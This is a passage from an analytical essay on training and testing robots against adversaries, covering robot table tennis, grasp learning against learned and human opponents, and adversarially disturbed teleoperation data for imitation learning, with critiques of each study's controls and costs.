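No human adversary discovered any of these five failures. Nobody in these tests watched the robot, found a weakness and then tried to exploit it. Chen and colleagues noticed the empty-handed robot while watching ordinary trials. Liu and colleagues worked out from the training data where a policy might take a shortcut, then confirmed it with a preset list of trials. Zhang and colleagues also chose their disturbances in advance.

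The best evidence of what happens when people look for a robot's weaknesses comes from table tennis, where opponents have good reason to find them. The comparison with manipulation is loose, because the robot hits a ball and never has to hold anything. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan et al., 2024), a Google DeepMind robot played 29 people it had never faced. It won every match against beginners, 55% against intermediate players and none against advanced ones.

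The researchers already knew of four weaknesses: heavy underspin (backspin), very fast balls, very low balls, and balls that landed close to the net. After each game, they asked the players about their strategy. In the first game, most had none or were testing what the robot could do. By the second and third games, skilled players had found weaknesses, especially against underspin. Those who mentioned underspin were significantly more likely to have won. Match data confirmed this weakness. The robot returned only half the balls with moderate underspin, and soon none as the spin increased.

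So the players mostly rediscovered what the researchers knew, but they did it within a game or two. They also combined weaknesses in a single shot. An underspin ball stays low after it bounces, and a safety rule kept the paddle away from the table, so the shot exploited both the robot's trouble with spin and its limited reach. Skilled players exploited the scoring as well. The robot couldn't serve, so the human always did, and to make up for this, nobody could lose a point on a serve. These players repeatedly tried risky serves at the edge of what the robot could return.

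Some intermediate players spotted the robot's weaknesses but couldn't hit the shots needed to exploit them, and beginners mostly didn't find the weaknesses. A tester who recruits only novices may therefore overestimate the robot.

Human play had also shaped the robot's training. The team first recorded the position, speed and spin of each ball in 40 minutes of play between people, along with some balls from a machine. They trained the robot in simulation to return those balls, let people play against it, added the new balls to the collection, and trained it again, favoring the types of ball it returned least often. They repeated this seven times for rallies and twice for serves, over three months and with more than 50 opponents, and ended with about 17,600 balls. Each round exposed new weaknesses and supplied data to correct them, and the robot's performance was still improving at the end.

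But this method collects only the shots that people choose to play. Underspin balls made up 9% of the final rally data and 5% of the serves. More of them might have helped, but the safety rule would still have limited how low the paddle could go.

Newer robots are harder for people to beat. According to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*, Sony AI's robot Ace won three of five matches against elite players but lost both of its matches against professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that, for Ace's next matches, the company added shots from those matches and from later ones against professionals to the training data, and improved the hardware and simulation. Between February and April 2026, Ace beat seven of eight professionals at least once.

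One of them, the Olympic silver medalist Miu Hirano, said that human opponents' emotions make their weaknesses easy to spot, and that she could not play mind games with a robot. She still thought that a man with a better serve or more power might beat it. Most of these players met Ace on only one day, so they had little time to learn how it plays. The exception, Shiomi, won a quarter of the matches on a first visit and none three weeks later, though Sony AI may have improved the robot in between.

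When a robot loses for simpler reasons, its opponent has little to discover. *KlaskTron* (2026) describes a robot that plays a tabletop game and won one of ten games against a recreational player. It often chose the right direction and speed for its shot but missed the ball by about a centimeter, a fault the researchers could measure without an opponent.

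## Training a grasp on whether an opponent can take the object

A robot can learn a firmer grip by training against an opponent that tries to take the object away. The opponent can pull a bottle free more easily when the robot holds it by the neck than around the middle. Whether the robot keeps the bottle can therefore serve as the training signal, so nobody has to define a good grip in advance.

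In 2016, Pinto and colleagues trained a robot to grasp by having it try to break its own grip. In 2019, Duan and colleagues used people as the opponents instead. Their study is still the most direct test of whether a human opponent helps a robot learn to grasp.

### A robot that attacks its own grip

Pinto and colleagues used a Baxter, a research robot with two arms. One arm picked up an object, and an adversary then tried to dislodge it by shaking or snatching. The shaking adversary moved the same arm back and forth twice a second. It had 15 options, from five gripper orientations and three shaking directions. The snatching adversary used the other arm, which pushed its gripper onto the object, closed it and pulled. It could grab at nine points and four angles, for a total of 36 options.

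Both sides learned with the same kind of neural network. The grasping network scored the possible gripper angles for a patch of the camera image. The adversary's network took the same patch, rotated to line up with the gripper's fingers, and estimated the chance that each shake or snatch would dislodge the object.

The formal objective sets the two networks against each other:

min over W_p of [ L_p − α · min over W_a of L_a ]

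W_p and W_a are the adjustable weights of the grasping network and the adversary's network. L_p is 0 if the robot lifts the object and 1 if it doesn't. L_a is 0 if the adversary dislodges the object and 1 if it fails. The adversary's network is trained to minimize L_a, while the grasping network is trained to minimize L_p and maximize L_a. The factor α determines how much L_a counts relative to L_p, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training without the adversary.

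In practice, the grasping network learned from a target value for each grasp the robot had tried:

- 0, if the grasp failed
- 1 − α · max Φ, if the grasp succeeded

Φ is the adversary network's estimate of the probability that a given shake will dislodge the object, and the max is its value for the most dangerous shake. For example, the best shake against each grip might have a 90% chance of dislodging a bottle held by the neck and a 10% chance of dislodging one held around the middle. With α = 0.5, the neck grasp gets a target of 0.55 and the middle grasp gets 0.95, whereas ordinary training would have given both a target of 1.

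The target depends on the adversary's prediction, so a weak grip that survives one shake by luck still gets a low value. An untrained adversary can't distinguish dangerous shakes from harmless ones, so the team first applied random shakes to objects picked up by a grasping network trained on 40,000 earlier grasps. They trained the first adversary on the results, then used its predictions to set the targets for retraining the grasping network. In each later round, the robot collected new grasps, the adversary applied its most promising shake to every successful one, and the team retrained the adversary and then the grasping network.

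The gripper could squeeze with up to 35 newtons, but the team limited it to 7 during training to favor the adversary. Over three rounds of shaking, the robot attempted about 9,000 grasps and lifted the object in 2,400. Most of these grips held, and the adversary dislodged 500. In two rounds of snatching, the robot attempted another 2,000 grasps, lifted the object in 700 and lost it to the adversary in 200 of those. Most attempts failed to lift the object because the robot sampled among many possible grasps instead of always using the one it rated highest.

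### Better lifting, with one exception

The comparison policy was trained without an adversary but on more data, 56,000 grasps compared with about 51,000 for the adversarial policy. Pinto and colleagues reasoned that two robots can collect grasps in parallel when they aren't competing, so a fair comparison should give the policy without an adversary more data. They tested each policy ten times on each of ten objects the robot had never seen.

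| Training | Weak grip | Strong grip |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 47% | 68% |
| Shaking adversary | 58% | 80% |
| Shaking, then snatching | 65% | 82% |

The weak-grip test used the same 7-newton force as training. The strong-grip test used full force, rubber on the fingers, and ten times as many image patches for the policy to evaluate, so the two columns differ in more than force.

The adversary did not help immediately. After the first round of shaking, the weak-grip success rate was 43%, slightly below the comparison policy, and it then rose to 52% and 58%. With snatching, it dipped to 55% and then rose to 65%. Because the snatching rounds started from the policy already trained against shaking, the experiment can't show whether snatching is a better attack or whether two more rounds of any attack would have done as well.

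The gains were also uneven. With the strong grip, results improved for five objects, stayed the same for four and got worse for one. Successful lifts of the second of two water guns rose from three in ten to eight. A ring-shaped toy went from no lifts with the weak grip to ten out of ten with the strong one, whatever the training, so that gain came from the changes in the test conditions, not the adversary. The one object with worse results was a hand tool, which the policy trained without an adversary lifted ten times out of ten and both adversarially trained policies lifted six times.

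Pinto and colleagues don't explain why the hand tool results got worse. With only ten tries, this could be bad luck, though the same training also reduced lifts with the weak grip from four to three. The training target also gives a reason to expect such results, because it lowers the score of any grip the adversary predicts it can break, even one that lifts the object every time. If the firmest place to hold a tool is also the hardest to hit accurately, a policy trained to choose firm grips will drop the tool more often when nobody is trying to take it.

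The final test had no opponent either, so nobody shook the object or pulled at it. A grasp counted as a success if the robot raised the object 30 centimeters. The experiment therefore shows that training against an adversary made the robot better at lifting new objects. The published figures don't measure whether its grips also became harder to break.

### Giving the job to a person

A learned adversary must discover things that a person already knows. Baxter's adversary needed random shakes and a round of training before it could choose well, whereas most adults can see at a glance that a bottle held by the neck will come loose. Duan and colleagues, who included Pinto, replaced the adversary's network with a human at a keyboard and moved the contest into simulation.

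They describe the training as a game with two moves. The robot sees an image of the scene, s, and chooses a grasp, which leads to a new state s⁺. If the robot has lifted the object, the person looks at s⁺ and chooses a pull, which leads to a final state s⁺⁺. The robot is trained to get a high reward, and the person tries to keep that reward low. This is a game of incomplete information because the robot doesn't know how the person chooses.

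The reward is

r = R_R − α · R_H

where R_R is 1 if the robot lifts the object and R_H is 1 if the person then takes it away. This leaves three possible results. A failed grasp earns 0, a grasp that holds against the pull earns 1, and a grasp that lifts the object but loses it earns 1 − α. With α = 0.5, the last of these is worth 0.5.

Suppose a neck grip lifts the bottle in 90% of attempts and a middle grip in 80%, because the body of the bottle is wider and harder to get the fingers around. Suppose also that a good pull takes the bottle from a neck grip 90% of the time and from a middle grip 10% of the time. If g is the chance of lifting and h is the chance of losing the object to the pull, the average reward is

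g × (1 − αh)

With α = 0, the neck grip is worth 0.9 and the middle grip 0.8, so the robot learns to hold bottles by the neck. With α = 0.5, the values are about 0.50 and 0.76, so it learns to hold them by the middle instead. In this example, the preference changes once α passes about 0.14.

A larger α widens the reward gap between secure and breakable grips, but it has a drawback early in training. At α = 1, a grasp that lifts the object and then loses it gets the same reward as one that never touched it. An untrained policy whose grips are all breakable would then always get zero, with no signal that lifting is progress. Any smaller α gives partial credit for the lift.

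### Learning only from the outcome of the pull

A robot has less information about a human opponent than the robot in the Baxter experiment had about its adversary. In that experiment, the adversary's network assigned a probability to every possible attack, so Pinto and colleagues could put the most dangerous one into the training target. A person presses one key without giving probabilities for the other attacks, so the robot can use only whether the object came loose.

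Using a human adversary makes training simpler because nobody has to collect data for an adversary network or keep two networks in balance while both are changing. The robot's own network works much as before. It takes an image and scores possible grasps, and training moves the score of the grasp the robot tried toward the reward it received. The network started from a model already trained on real grasps, so the participants were improving a robot that had some skill at grasping.

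But the robot now depends on the person choosing pulls well. If the person always finds the pull most likely to succeed, the average reward for a lifted object is 1 minus α times the true chance that this pull succeeds, which is the Baxter target with a perfect adversary. If the person chooses badly, weak grips survive and the robot learns that they are good.

There were six pulls to choose from: up, down, left, right, inward and outward. Suppose one of them takes the bottle from a neck grip 90% of the time and each of the others only 20%, while every pull has a 10% chance against the middle grip. With α = 0.5 and the same lifting rates as before, the average rewards depend heavily on who is pulling:

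| Opponent | Neck grip | Middle grip |
|---|---|---|
| Always finds the best pull | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Pulls in a random direction | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Never takes the object | 0.90 | 0.80 |

These invented numbers show why a skilled opponent could be valuable. A random opponent gives this robot almost no reason to prefer the firm grip, and an opponent who holds back teaches it to prefer the weak one.

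### The study with 25 participants

Duan and colleagues recruited 25 people and assigned five to each of five objects, which included a bottle and a stick. Each participant learned the controls and then played against the robot for about ten minutes, trying to take the object each time the robot grasped it. This produced 25 policies, each trained with one person and one object, and took about four hours of human work in total.

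The researchers expected the human-trained policies to beat policies trained under two other conditions. In one, a simulated adversary pulled on the object. In the other, the robot trained by itself and counted every lift as a success.

After training, a script ran 50 grasps with each policy, then pulled on the objects in random directions. The table below gives averages over the five objects in the published table. Its last column is the second figure divided by the first.

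| Opponent during training | Lifted the object | Still held it after a random pull | Share of lifts that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 47% | 70% |
| Simulated adversary | 59% | 47% | 80% |
| None | 47% | 26% | 55% |

In simulation, policies trained against a human opponent lifted the object 20 percentage points more often than policies trained without an opponent, and kept it 21 points more often. The difference was statistically significant. Ten minutes of obstruction from an ordinary person, without labels or demonstrations, produced this improvement.

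The human-trained policies did not show the expected advantage over those trained with the simulated adversary. They lifted the object somewhat more often, but after the random pull both were at 47%, and the study found no significant difference between them.

The last column of the table shows that a smaller share of the grips trained by people survived, although those grips should be harder to break if people understand stability better than a program does. The comparison is imperfect, because a policy that lifts more objects may be succeeding in awkward positions where any grip would be poor. Even so, it gives no support to the idea that human opponents produced firmer grips.

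### Why people had no clear advantage

Human insight can add little when there are only six pulls to choose from. A program that tries each direction a few times will soon learn which one works, and can then choose as well as a person who understood the physics from the start. A person's knowledge should matter more when there are too many options to try, as when someone uses a real hand and can grab the object anywhere, twist it, or change direction partway through.

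The shape of the object probably matters too. The published analysis found that the effect of the training method differed from object to object, and the stick and the bottle show how shape could cause this. A stick is much the same along its whole length, so its grips differ mainly in their distance from the middle, and the same pull is likely to expose each bad one. A program can learn that pull quickly. A bottle has a neck and a body, and a pull that frees it from a grip on one may not work against a grip on the other, so a person who looks at each grip before pulling ought to do better than a program with little experience.

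Many participants did not use that advantage. They tended to settle on one direction, and their pulls succeeded mostly near the beginning. Repeating a pull that works is a reasonable way to spend a ten-minute session. But once the robot has learned to resist that pull, it earns the full reward on every repetition and learns nothing about the other five directions. A learned adversary lowers its estimate of any attack that keeps failing, so it eventually tries another.

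One participant stopped opposing the robot and began to help it. If a person pulls in a harmless direction or presses the object further into the gripper, the grip survives and the robot receives the same reward of 1 as if it had withstood a serious attempt to take the object. This reward is more misleading for weaker grips. With five people per object, one such participant provides a fifth of the human training on that object.

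A researcher could identify participants who aren't trying by checking whose pulls almost never break grips that others break easily. Paying participants for each object they take might also keep them trying.

### One author against the program

Duan and colleagues also trained a single policy to grasp all five objects, with one of the authors playing the adversary. This policy lifted the object in 52% of tests and still held it after a random pull in 34%. For a policy trained against a simulated adversary, those figures were 28% and 22%.

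USC Viterbi's press office concluded from the 52% and 28% in this trial that robots learn best from "flesh-and-blood adversaries", and quoted Nikolaidis saying that people understand stability better than learned adversaries do. It also gave a success rate of 26.5% with a "human collaborator", a condition that isn't in the paper.

The trial suggests that a person can be a better opponent than a simulated adversary when the task is harder. A simulated adversary that faces five objects must learn a different attack for each from the same total amount of experience, while a person recognizes each object immediately. An expert may also be a better opponent than a volunteer. An author knows how the robot learns and which pulls will teach it something, and is unlikely to get bored or start helping the robot.

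But the trial compared only one policy from each condition, and the person pulling knew which result the team hoped for. The author-trained policy's advantage was also much smaller after the pull (12 points) than before it (24 points). About 65% of its lifts survived the pull, against 79% for the policy trained with the simulated adversary, the same pattern as in the main study. If training with people helped here, it did so by producing a robot that lifts more often, which the explanation about stability doesn't account for very well.

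### Weaknesses in the comparison

The paper compares the 25 human-trained policies with only ten others. Its table lists one training run per object with the simulated adversary and one per object with no adversary. The reported statistic, F(16, 38) = 3.07, is consistent with this count. Five objects and three training conditions make 15 groups, so 35 policies leave 20 degrees of freedom, and a test with two outcome measures has 2 × (20 − 1) = 38 denominator degrees of freedom.

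One run per object is a serious limitation because training involves chance. The same program with the same settings can produce a good policy in one run and a mediocre one in the next, depending on which grasps it happens to try first. Fifty test grasps measure a particular policy fairly well, but they don't measure how well the next policy from the same method would do. The human condition has five runs per object, though these mix differences between people with luck in training. Running each program five or ten times would have required no human time.

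A second weakness is that the final test uses random pulls. In the invented bottle example, the robot would keep hold of the bottle against random pulls in about 62% of attempts with the neck grip and 72% with the middle grip. Against an opponent who always found the best pull, it would keep hold in 9% of attempts with the neck grip and 72% with the middle grip. The random test makes the two grips look similar because most random pulls go in directions that even a weak grip can resist.

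This happens with real policies too. In *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a block and put it in a given place while a second arm tried to stop it. The second arm learned to push the block off the table before the first arm reached it, or to stretch across and block the way. Against this opponent, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in about 50% of attempts and an ordinary policy in about 30%. When the second arm moved at random, the adversarially trained policy succeeded in just over 64% of attempts, slightly less often than the ordinary one. The random test alone would have shown no benefit from adversarial training.

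In a second experiment from the same paper, a three-fingered claw turned an object while something interfered with its motors. The size of the interference is relative to the largest command the policy can give.

| Interference | Size | Adversarially trained | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | 98% | 88% |
| Learned opponent | 0.5 | 86% | 2% |
| Random | 0.8 | 94% | 82% |
| Learned opponent | 0.8 | 4% | 0% |

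At a size of 0.5, the two policies differ by 10 points under random interference and by 84 points against the learned opponent. At 0.8, the opponent is so strong that both policies nearly always fail, and the difference disappears again. When Jian and colleagues moved the policies to a physical claw, the adversarially trained policy was again more robust.

These figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because the test used the opponent that the robust policy had trained against, which was new to the ordinary policy. A fairer test would use an opponent that was new to both.

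This makes the tie at 47% in the human study hard to interpret. The grips trained against people may have resisted a clever pull better or worse than those trained against the simulated adversary, and random pulls could have hidden either difference. The obvious test would have been to have new participants attack all 35 policies without knowing which was which. At 50 grasps per policy and ten seconds per pull, the 1,750 pulls would have taken about five hours, roughly as much human time as the training took.

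A third gap is that the robot was never trained against random pulls, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from having an intelligent opponent and how much from having any disturbance at all. This comparison would have been particularly informative because the final test used random pulls, and a policy trained on them would already have practiced against the same kind of disturbance.

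### How far random forces and computed opponents can go

Later work on robot hands gives some reason to think that random forces would have worked well. *Into My Arms* describes simulated robots that learn to carry a large ball or a person.

In training for *Into My Arms* (2026), a program had a 10% chance at every time step of shoving the ball or the person's chest with a force of 300 to 500 newtons. The robots developed tighter holds, although tightness was not part of the reward.

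A robot that must carry an object to the end of a task already loses reward for dropping it, so a random shove penalizes a loose hold without any special reward term for the opponent. The grasping robots of 2016 and 2019 made one decision per attempt and received their reward at the moment of the lift, so their training needed another way to penalize a loose grip.

Training now routinely includes random forces. *Mana* (2026), which teaches robot hands to use tools with moving parts, pushes the tool at every step with a random force whose typical size is between 5% and 20% of the tool's weight. It also varies the weight, the friction and the strength of the motors, and describes this kind of variation as essential for physical robustness. A simulator can apply millions of random pushes in the time a human participant takes to read the instructions.

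When a grip has one rare weakness, few random pushes will hit it. A computer can search for that weakness directly if it knows the shapes of the hand and the object. *Adversarial Game-Theoretic Algorithm for Dexterous Grasp Synthesis* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) treats grasping as a game in which one player positions the fingers and the other looks for the largest small movement that would let the object slip between them. The players take turns for up to ten rounds, and the first player wins if the object can no longer move. Neither player learns from experience, and the calculation takes about a second or less.

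In simulation, removing the opponent cut success from about 76% to 35% on a four-fingered hand and from 75% to 41% on a five-fingered one. A grasp counted as successful if the object moved less than two centimeters when pushed in six directions for a second each. The standard push was only about 5% of the object's weight, but the method kept its advantage over the version without an opponent when the researchers raised the push to roughly three-quarters of the weight. However, the calculation ignores friction, so the hand tries to enclose objects that a person would simply squeeze, and the method does poorly on hammers and large boxes that no hand can enclose.

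A computed or learned opponent can also be too strong. In *GraspARL*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated arm to pick up an object from a moving plate while a learned adversary steered the plate away. Because fleeing is much easier than grasping, they rewarded the adversary for keeping its distance rather than giving it the opposite of the robot's reward. They also gave the robot extra reward for getting its gripper into position around the object.

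They also found that the robot adapted too closely to its current opponent's behavior, the same problem that arises when a participant keeps repeating one pull. To counter this, they saved earlier versions of the adversary and trained the robot further against a random selection of them. A human study could do something similar by having several people take turns against the same robot, which Duan and colleagues did not try in their main experiment.

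### No physical version so far

In 2019 Nikolaidis told USC Viterbi that he hoped to have the system working on a real robot arm within a year. Neither an experiment on a real arm nor a replication in simulation appears to have been published.

The group itself extended the idea to a platform on which people guide a robot's curriculum, according to an abstract of Duan's doctoral thesis published by USC's Media Communications Lab. *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2022) reports on that platform, where people watch a program learn and make its task easier or harder so that it reaches the level of skill they want. The challenge should still be neither trivial nor impossible, but the person is more like a coach than an opponent and does not try to take an object from the robot.

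On physical robots, people still pull on objects after training has ended. In tests for *RL-100* (2025), they dragged a towel while a robot folded it, twisted a part against the robot's unscrewing motion, and pushed a box during folding. The policies succeeded in 96% of these trials on average. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* attributes its robots' recoveries from a forced-open gripper to their own exploration during training. *Real-Time Force Regulation for Whole-Hand Dexterous Grasping* (2026) and *RobustDexGrasp* (2025) also test physical hands against outside forces without training on a human opponent.

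These results show that a robot can train without a person and still learn to keep hold of an object that an opponent tries to take. None of these projects compared this with training against a person, so a person might still help. The physical tests of adversarial training have also been undemanding. The hands in the 2025 grasping game succeeded in 85% and 87.5% of 40 trials each, but they only had to hold the object for three seconds while nobody touched it. The robot in *GraspARL* chased an object on a small toy-like car moving at random at about five centimeters a second, and caught it in seven of ten attempts.

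The 2019 study would be harder to run with a physical robot. Ten minutes is enough for many grasps in a simulator that resets itself, but with a real robot someone has to put the object back after each loss. The pulls would also vary in strength, which the keyboard prevented. However, a person with a string or a stick could pull at any angle, jerk or twist the object, and respond to the grip they saw. The study's six keys gave participants almost no way to use what they know about objects, so no experiment has yet tested whether that knowledge would help a robot.

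## Disturbing the demonstrator while training data are recorded

In imitation learning, no reward penalizes the robot for losing an object, so a human adversary has to help by disturbing the demonstrator. The demonstrator corrects for each disturbance, and the policy trains on the corrections.

Siyuan Huang, Yue Liao and colleagues, several of them at the robot maker AgiBot, proposed this method in March 2025 in *Adversarial Data Collection*.

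### Two operators and one recording

One person teleoperates the robot through a simple task, such as putting an orange on a green plate, while a second person, the adversary, stands by the table and interferes. While the gripper is far from the orange, the adversary can move the orange to a random place on the table. Once the gripper comes within 15 centimeters, the adversary pushes or turns the orange so that the teleoperator's planned grasp no longer works. The adversary can do the same to the plate. After the robot has picked up the orange, the adversary can change the instruction, for example by naming a purple plate instead of the green one.

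The teleoperator must respond to each change as it happens by steering to the new position, turning the gripper or retrying the grasp. The computer records the whole sequence as one episode. Afterwards, someone labels the grasping and placing phases and checks that each part of the recording has the right instruction. Otherwise, the training data would pair an instruction to use the green plate with a recording of the robot carrying an orange to the purple one.

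The adversary in this method opposes the teleoperator before the policy has been trained, and so can only guess where the policy will fail. In the 2019 grasping study, by contrast, participants could see what the robot did badly and target those weaknesses.

### Why interruptions suit a policy without memory

π0 has no memory of earlier images. Like many VLA models, it chooses its movement a from the current camera images V and the current instruction L:

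p(a | V, L)

Training therefore splits each recording into examples, each containing images, an instruction and a movement. If someone moves the orange 20 centimeters halfway through a recording, the later frames are examples of how to reach it in its new position, so the policy doesn't have to detect the interference.

This makes disturbances an efficient way to add variety. An ordinary 25-second recording at 30 frames a second contains 750 frames, most of which look almost the same as the frames before and after. Huang and colleagues estimate the redundancy at more than 70%. If the adversary moves the orange three times, one recording contains four different reaches, without anyone stopping to reset the scene. Late pushes are especially useful because they leave the gripper low with the orange beside it, a position that clean demonstrations rarely show.

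The paper calls this information density and defines it as

ρ = E[ |U(E)| ]

where E is an episode and U(E) is the set of examples that remain after removing those that are functionally equivalent to another. The average size of that set is ρ. Huang and colleagues illustrate the idea with pictures from the wrist camera, which show the orange from many more angles in the disturbed recordings, rather than by calculating ρ for the two datasets.

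For each image, π0 outputs a short sequence of movements. If an image was recorded just before a push, its target sequence in the training data includes the teleoperator's response to that push, which π0 can't predict from the image. If the sequence lasts one second and the adversary interferes three times, this problem affects about three seconds of a 40-second recording. That is probably tolerable, and a careful team could cut those frames.

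### What π0 learned from the disturbed recordings

Huang and colleagues started from a version of π0 trained on AgiBot's large robot dataset. They fine-tuned one copy on 120 ordinary episodes (90,000 frames) and another on 80 disturbed ones (96,000 frames). The task was to grasp a named fruit and put it on a named plate. Neither set of episodes included the robot placing a kiwi, so placing a kiwi in the test shows whether a policy can apply a placing movement to a new fruit.

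The researchers ran each task ten times and scored picking and placing separately. This table averages those scores.

| Test | Ordinary data | Disturbed data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard table height, fruit near the center | 93% | 100% |
| Standard height, fruit anywhere | 0% | 100% |
| Second height, fruit near the center | 60% | 100% |
| Second height, fruit anywhere | 0% | 100% |
| Extreme height, fruit near the center | 27% | 67% |
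| Extreme height, fruit anywhere | 0% | 77% |
| Plate moved during the trial | 0% | 83% |
| Fruit moved during the trial | 0% | 93% |
| Instruction changed before the grasp | 0% | 100% |
| Instruction changed during the grasp | 0% | 65% |
| Instruction changed after the grasp | 0% | 100% |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 0% | 55% |
| Head camera blacked out | 0% | 55% |

Ten trials are enough to detect gaps this large. If two policies were equally good, a split of eight successes to none would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons.

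The kiwi results are less impressive than the paper suggests. With the kiwi near the center, the policy trained on ordinary data placed it in all ten trials at each of the first two heights, so it could already apply the movement to a new fruit without recordings in which the demonstrator was disturbed. At the extreme height, again with the kiwi near the center, neither policy placed it in any trial.

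Changed instructions caused trouble only during the grasp. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is the hardest moment because the robot has to abandon a nearly finished movement and choose another target. Another possible explanation is that the adversary changed instructions after successful grasps when the training data were recorded, so the policy had practiced those changes but not changes during the grasp. A change after the grasp is also easier than some of the changes in the LangSwitch test, because a robot that must switch plates can keep hold of the fruit.

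For the camera test, the researchers replaced one camera's image with zeros. Attention maps showed that the policy trained on disturbed data attended mainly to the working cameras, while the other policy often attended mainly to irrelevant features such as the table's edge. The disturbed recordings contain more moments when a hand or the gripper hides the fruit from one camera, which could explain the difference. But if the fruit could be anywhere on the table in this test, the policy trained on ordinary data would have scored zero even with all its cameras working.

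The robot also tried again after missing a peach. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the teleoperators' own mistakes, since a person who is being disturbed sometimes closes the gripper on nothing, and the recording then includes the second attempt. This plausibly explains how disturbances could teach a robot not to carry on with an empty gripper, but the evidence is one illustrated case, without a rate. The robot also took fruit from a person's moving hand and worked on tables covered with cloths that were absent from the training data, but these results are likewise illustrated without rates.

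### Oscillation in a smaller model

Huang and colleagues first tried the method on ACT, a much smaller imitation-learning model, which they trained to pick up a transparent plastic cup by the handle and put it on a plate. They collected equal amounts of ordinary and disturbed data. The hardware was unstable, so they describe the results without giving success rates.

The disturbed data made the policy more robust and better at generalizing, but the gripper began to oscillate during the grasp when the height of the cup varied. The researchers suggest this may be because depth is harder to judge from images when the height changes, or because a small model may not be able to learn so many situations when the recorded movements are also less consistent.

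The second reason is that disturbed recordings can show different responses to the same gripper position. In ordinary recordings, an operator who sees the gripper above a cup nearly always lowers it. In disturbed recordings, one operator may lower the gripper, another may back off to turn it, and a third may still be finishing a correction from the last push. A model that can't distinguish these situations may switch between the responses. Disturbed recordings are therefore harder to imitate as well as more varied, so a team with a small model can't assume that the π0 result will carry over.

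### One fifth of the data

The paper's most striking comparison is between all the ordinary data and only a fifth of the disturbed data (about 16 episodes). These success rates are for the standard table height.

| Training data | Pick, fixed scene | Place, fixed scene | Pick, with disturbance | Place, with disturbance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
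| 20% of disturbed | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 50% of disturbed | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| All disturbed | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The policy that scored 0.24 did very well in the kind of scene it had trained on and failed completely in every other. Its 0.50 for picking is the average of ten successes in ten attempts with the fruit near the center and none with the fruit elsewhere. Its 0.45 for placing is likewise the average of 0.90 near the center and zero elsewhere. The overall score mostly reflects how many of the test scenes were unfamiliar. A tester who kept the fruit near the center would have reported close to 0.95 for the fixed scenes.

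Comparisons within the disturbed data are easier to interpret, because all three versions came from the same collection procedure. The average rose from 0.65 with 20% of the data to 0.89 with all of it. There is still some noise, since the full dataset gave perfect scores at this height in the first table of results but 0.90 and 0.88 in the second.

### The cost in human time

Disturbed data look slightly cheaper than ordinary data in the paper's accounts, at 45.8 milliseconds of recording and labeling per frame against 46.7. This counts the time of only one operator during the recording. Counting both for the whole recording gives

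(2 × 40 s + 15 s) × 80 / 96,000 = 79 ms per frame

where 40 seconds is the length of a disturbed recording and 15 seconds is the time for labeling it.

| | Ordinary | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 120 | 80 |
| Recording time per episode | 25 s | 40 s |
| Labeling time per episode | 10 s | 15 s |
| Time per frame, one operator | 46.7 ms | 45.8 ms |
| Time per frame, both operators | 46.7 ms | 79.2 ms |
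| Total human time | 70 min | 127 min |

Huang and colleagues reply that the second person needs much less skill than a teleoperator and works only intermittently. The point about skill is a good one. If an hour of the adversary's time costs half as much as an hour of the teleoperator's, each frame of disturbed data costs as much as about 63 milliseconds of the teleoperator's time. The point about intermittent work is weaker, because nobody can do much else between disturbances in a 40-second recording.

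The frame counts match the recording times exactly at 30 frames a second, so neither column includes time spent resetting the scene between episodes. Including it would favor the disturbed method, which needs fewer resets. If one person resets the scene, the two methods take the same person-time per frame when each reset takes about 65 seconds. Putting a fruit back on a table takes far less than that, but refolding laundry or refilling a jug might not.

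The method could take more human time per frame and still be worthwhile. Recording a fifth of the disturbed data took about 25 minutes of human time, counting both operators, compared with 70 minutes for all the ordinary data. If the disturbances caused the difference between 0.65 and 0.24, they easily justified the second operator's time.

### Was it the adversary?

The two datasets differ in more than the presence of an adversary. In the ordinary recordings, the fruit lay near the center of a table at one height. In the disturbed recordings, the fruit was placed across the whole table, and the table's height varied. Both changes would help a policy even if nobody interfered during recording.

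The policy trained on ordinary data failed every time the fruit was away from the center, even when nobody touched anything. The tests with moved objects and changed instructions also placed the fruit all over the table, so the policy would have scored zero in them without any disturbance. Its zeros therefore don't measure how well it copes with disturbance. To measure that, the researchers would have had to start with the fruit near the center and move it a short way, still within the familiar area.

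A proper control needs at least one more dataset, and preferably two:

| Dataset | Starting positions and heights | During the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Center, one height | Nobody interferes |
| Varied | Whole table, all heights | Nobody interferes |
| Random | Whole table, all heights | A person makes the moves a program chooses |
| Adversarial | Whole table, all heights | A person chooses the moves |

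The varied dataset is essential because if it produced a policy as good as the adversarial one, a team could get the same benefit by moving the fruit between recordings. Comparing the varied and random datasets would show what interruptions add, and comparing the random and adversarial datasets would show whether human judgment makes the interruptions more useful. All four policies would need the same tests, both with and without disturbances.

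How the researchers match the datasets matters, because with equal numbers of episodes the disturbed datasets would contain more frames. *MOVE* (2025), which proposes collecting demonstrations while objects are in motion, uses a better rule. It gives the same total number of robot steps to its own method, ordinary collection and a version of adversarial data collection. That version moves the object to a random position at intervals, so it resembles the random dataset above more than the adversarial one. Counting steps still leaves out the second operator's time. If the datasets were matched on human time, the 127 minutes spent on the disturbed recordings would have been enough for about 217 ordinary ones, not counting resets.

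A memoryless policy trained on the varied dataset would probably handle many of the moved-fruit trials, because after the move the task is an ordinary reach from an unusual starting point. It would probably do worse after a late push, when the gripper is already low and beside the fruit. *HyperSim* (2026) provides some evidence that training on disturbances has a separate benefit. It reports that π0 recovered better from a person's interference when it also trained on simulated versions of that interference.

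### A warning from question answering

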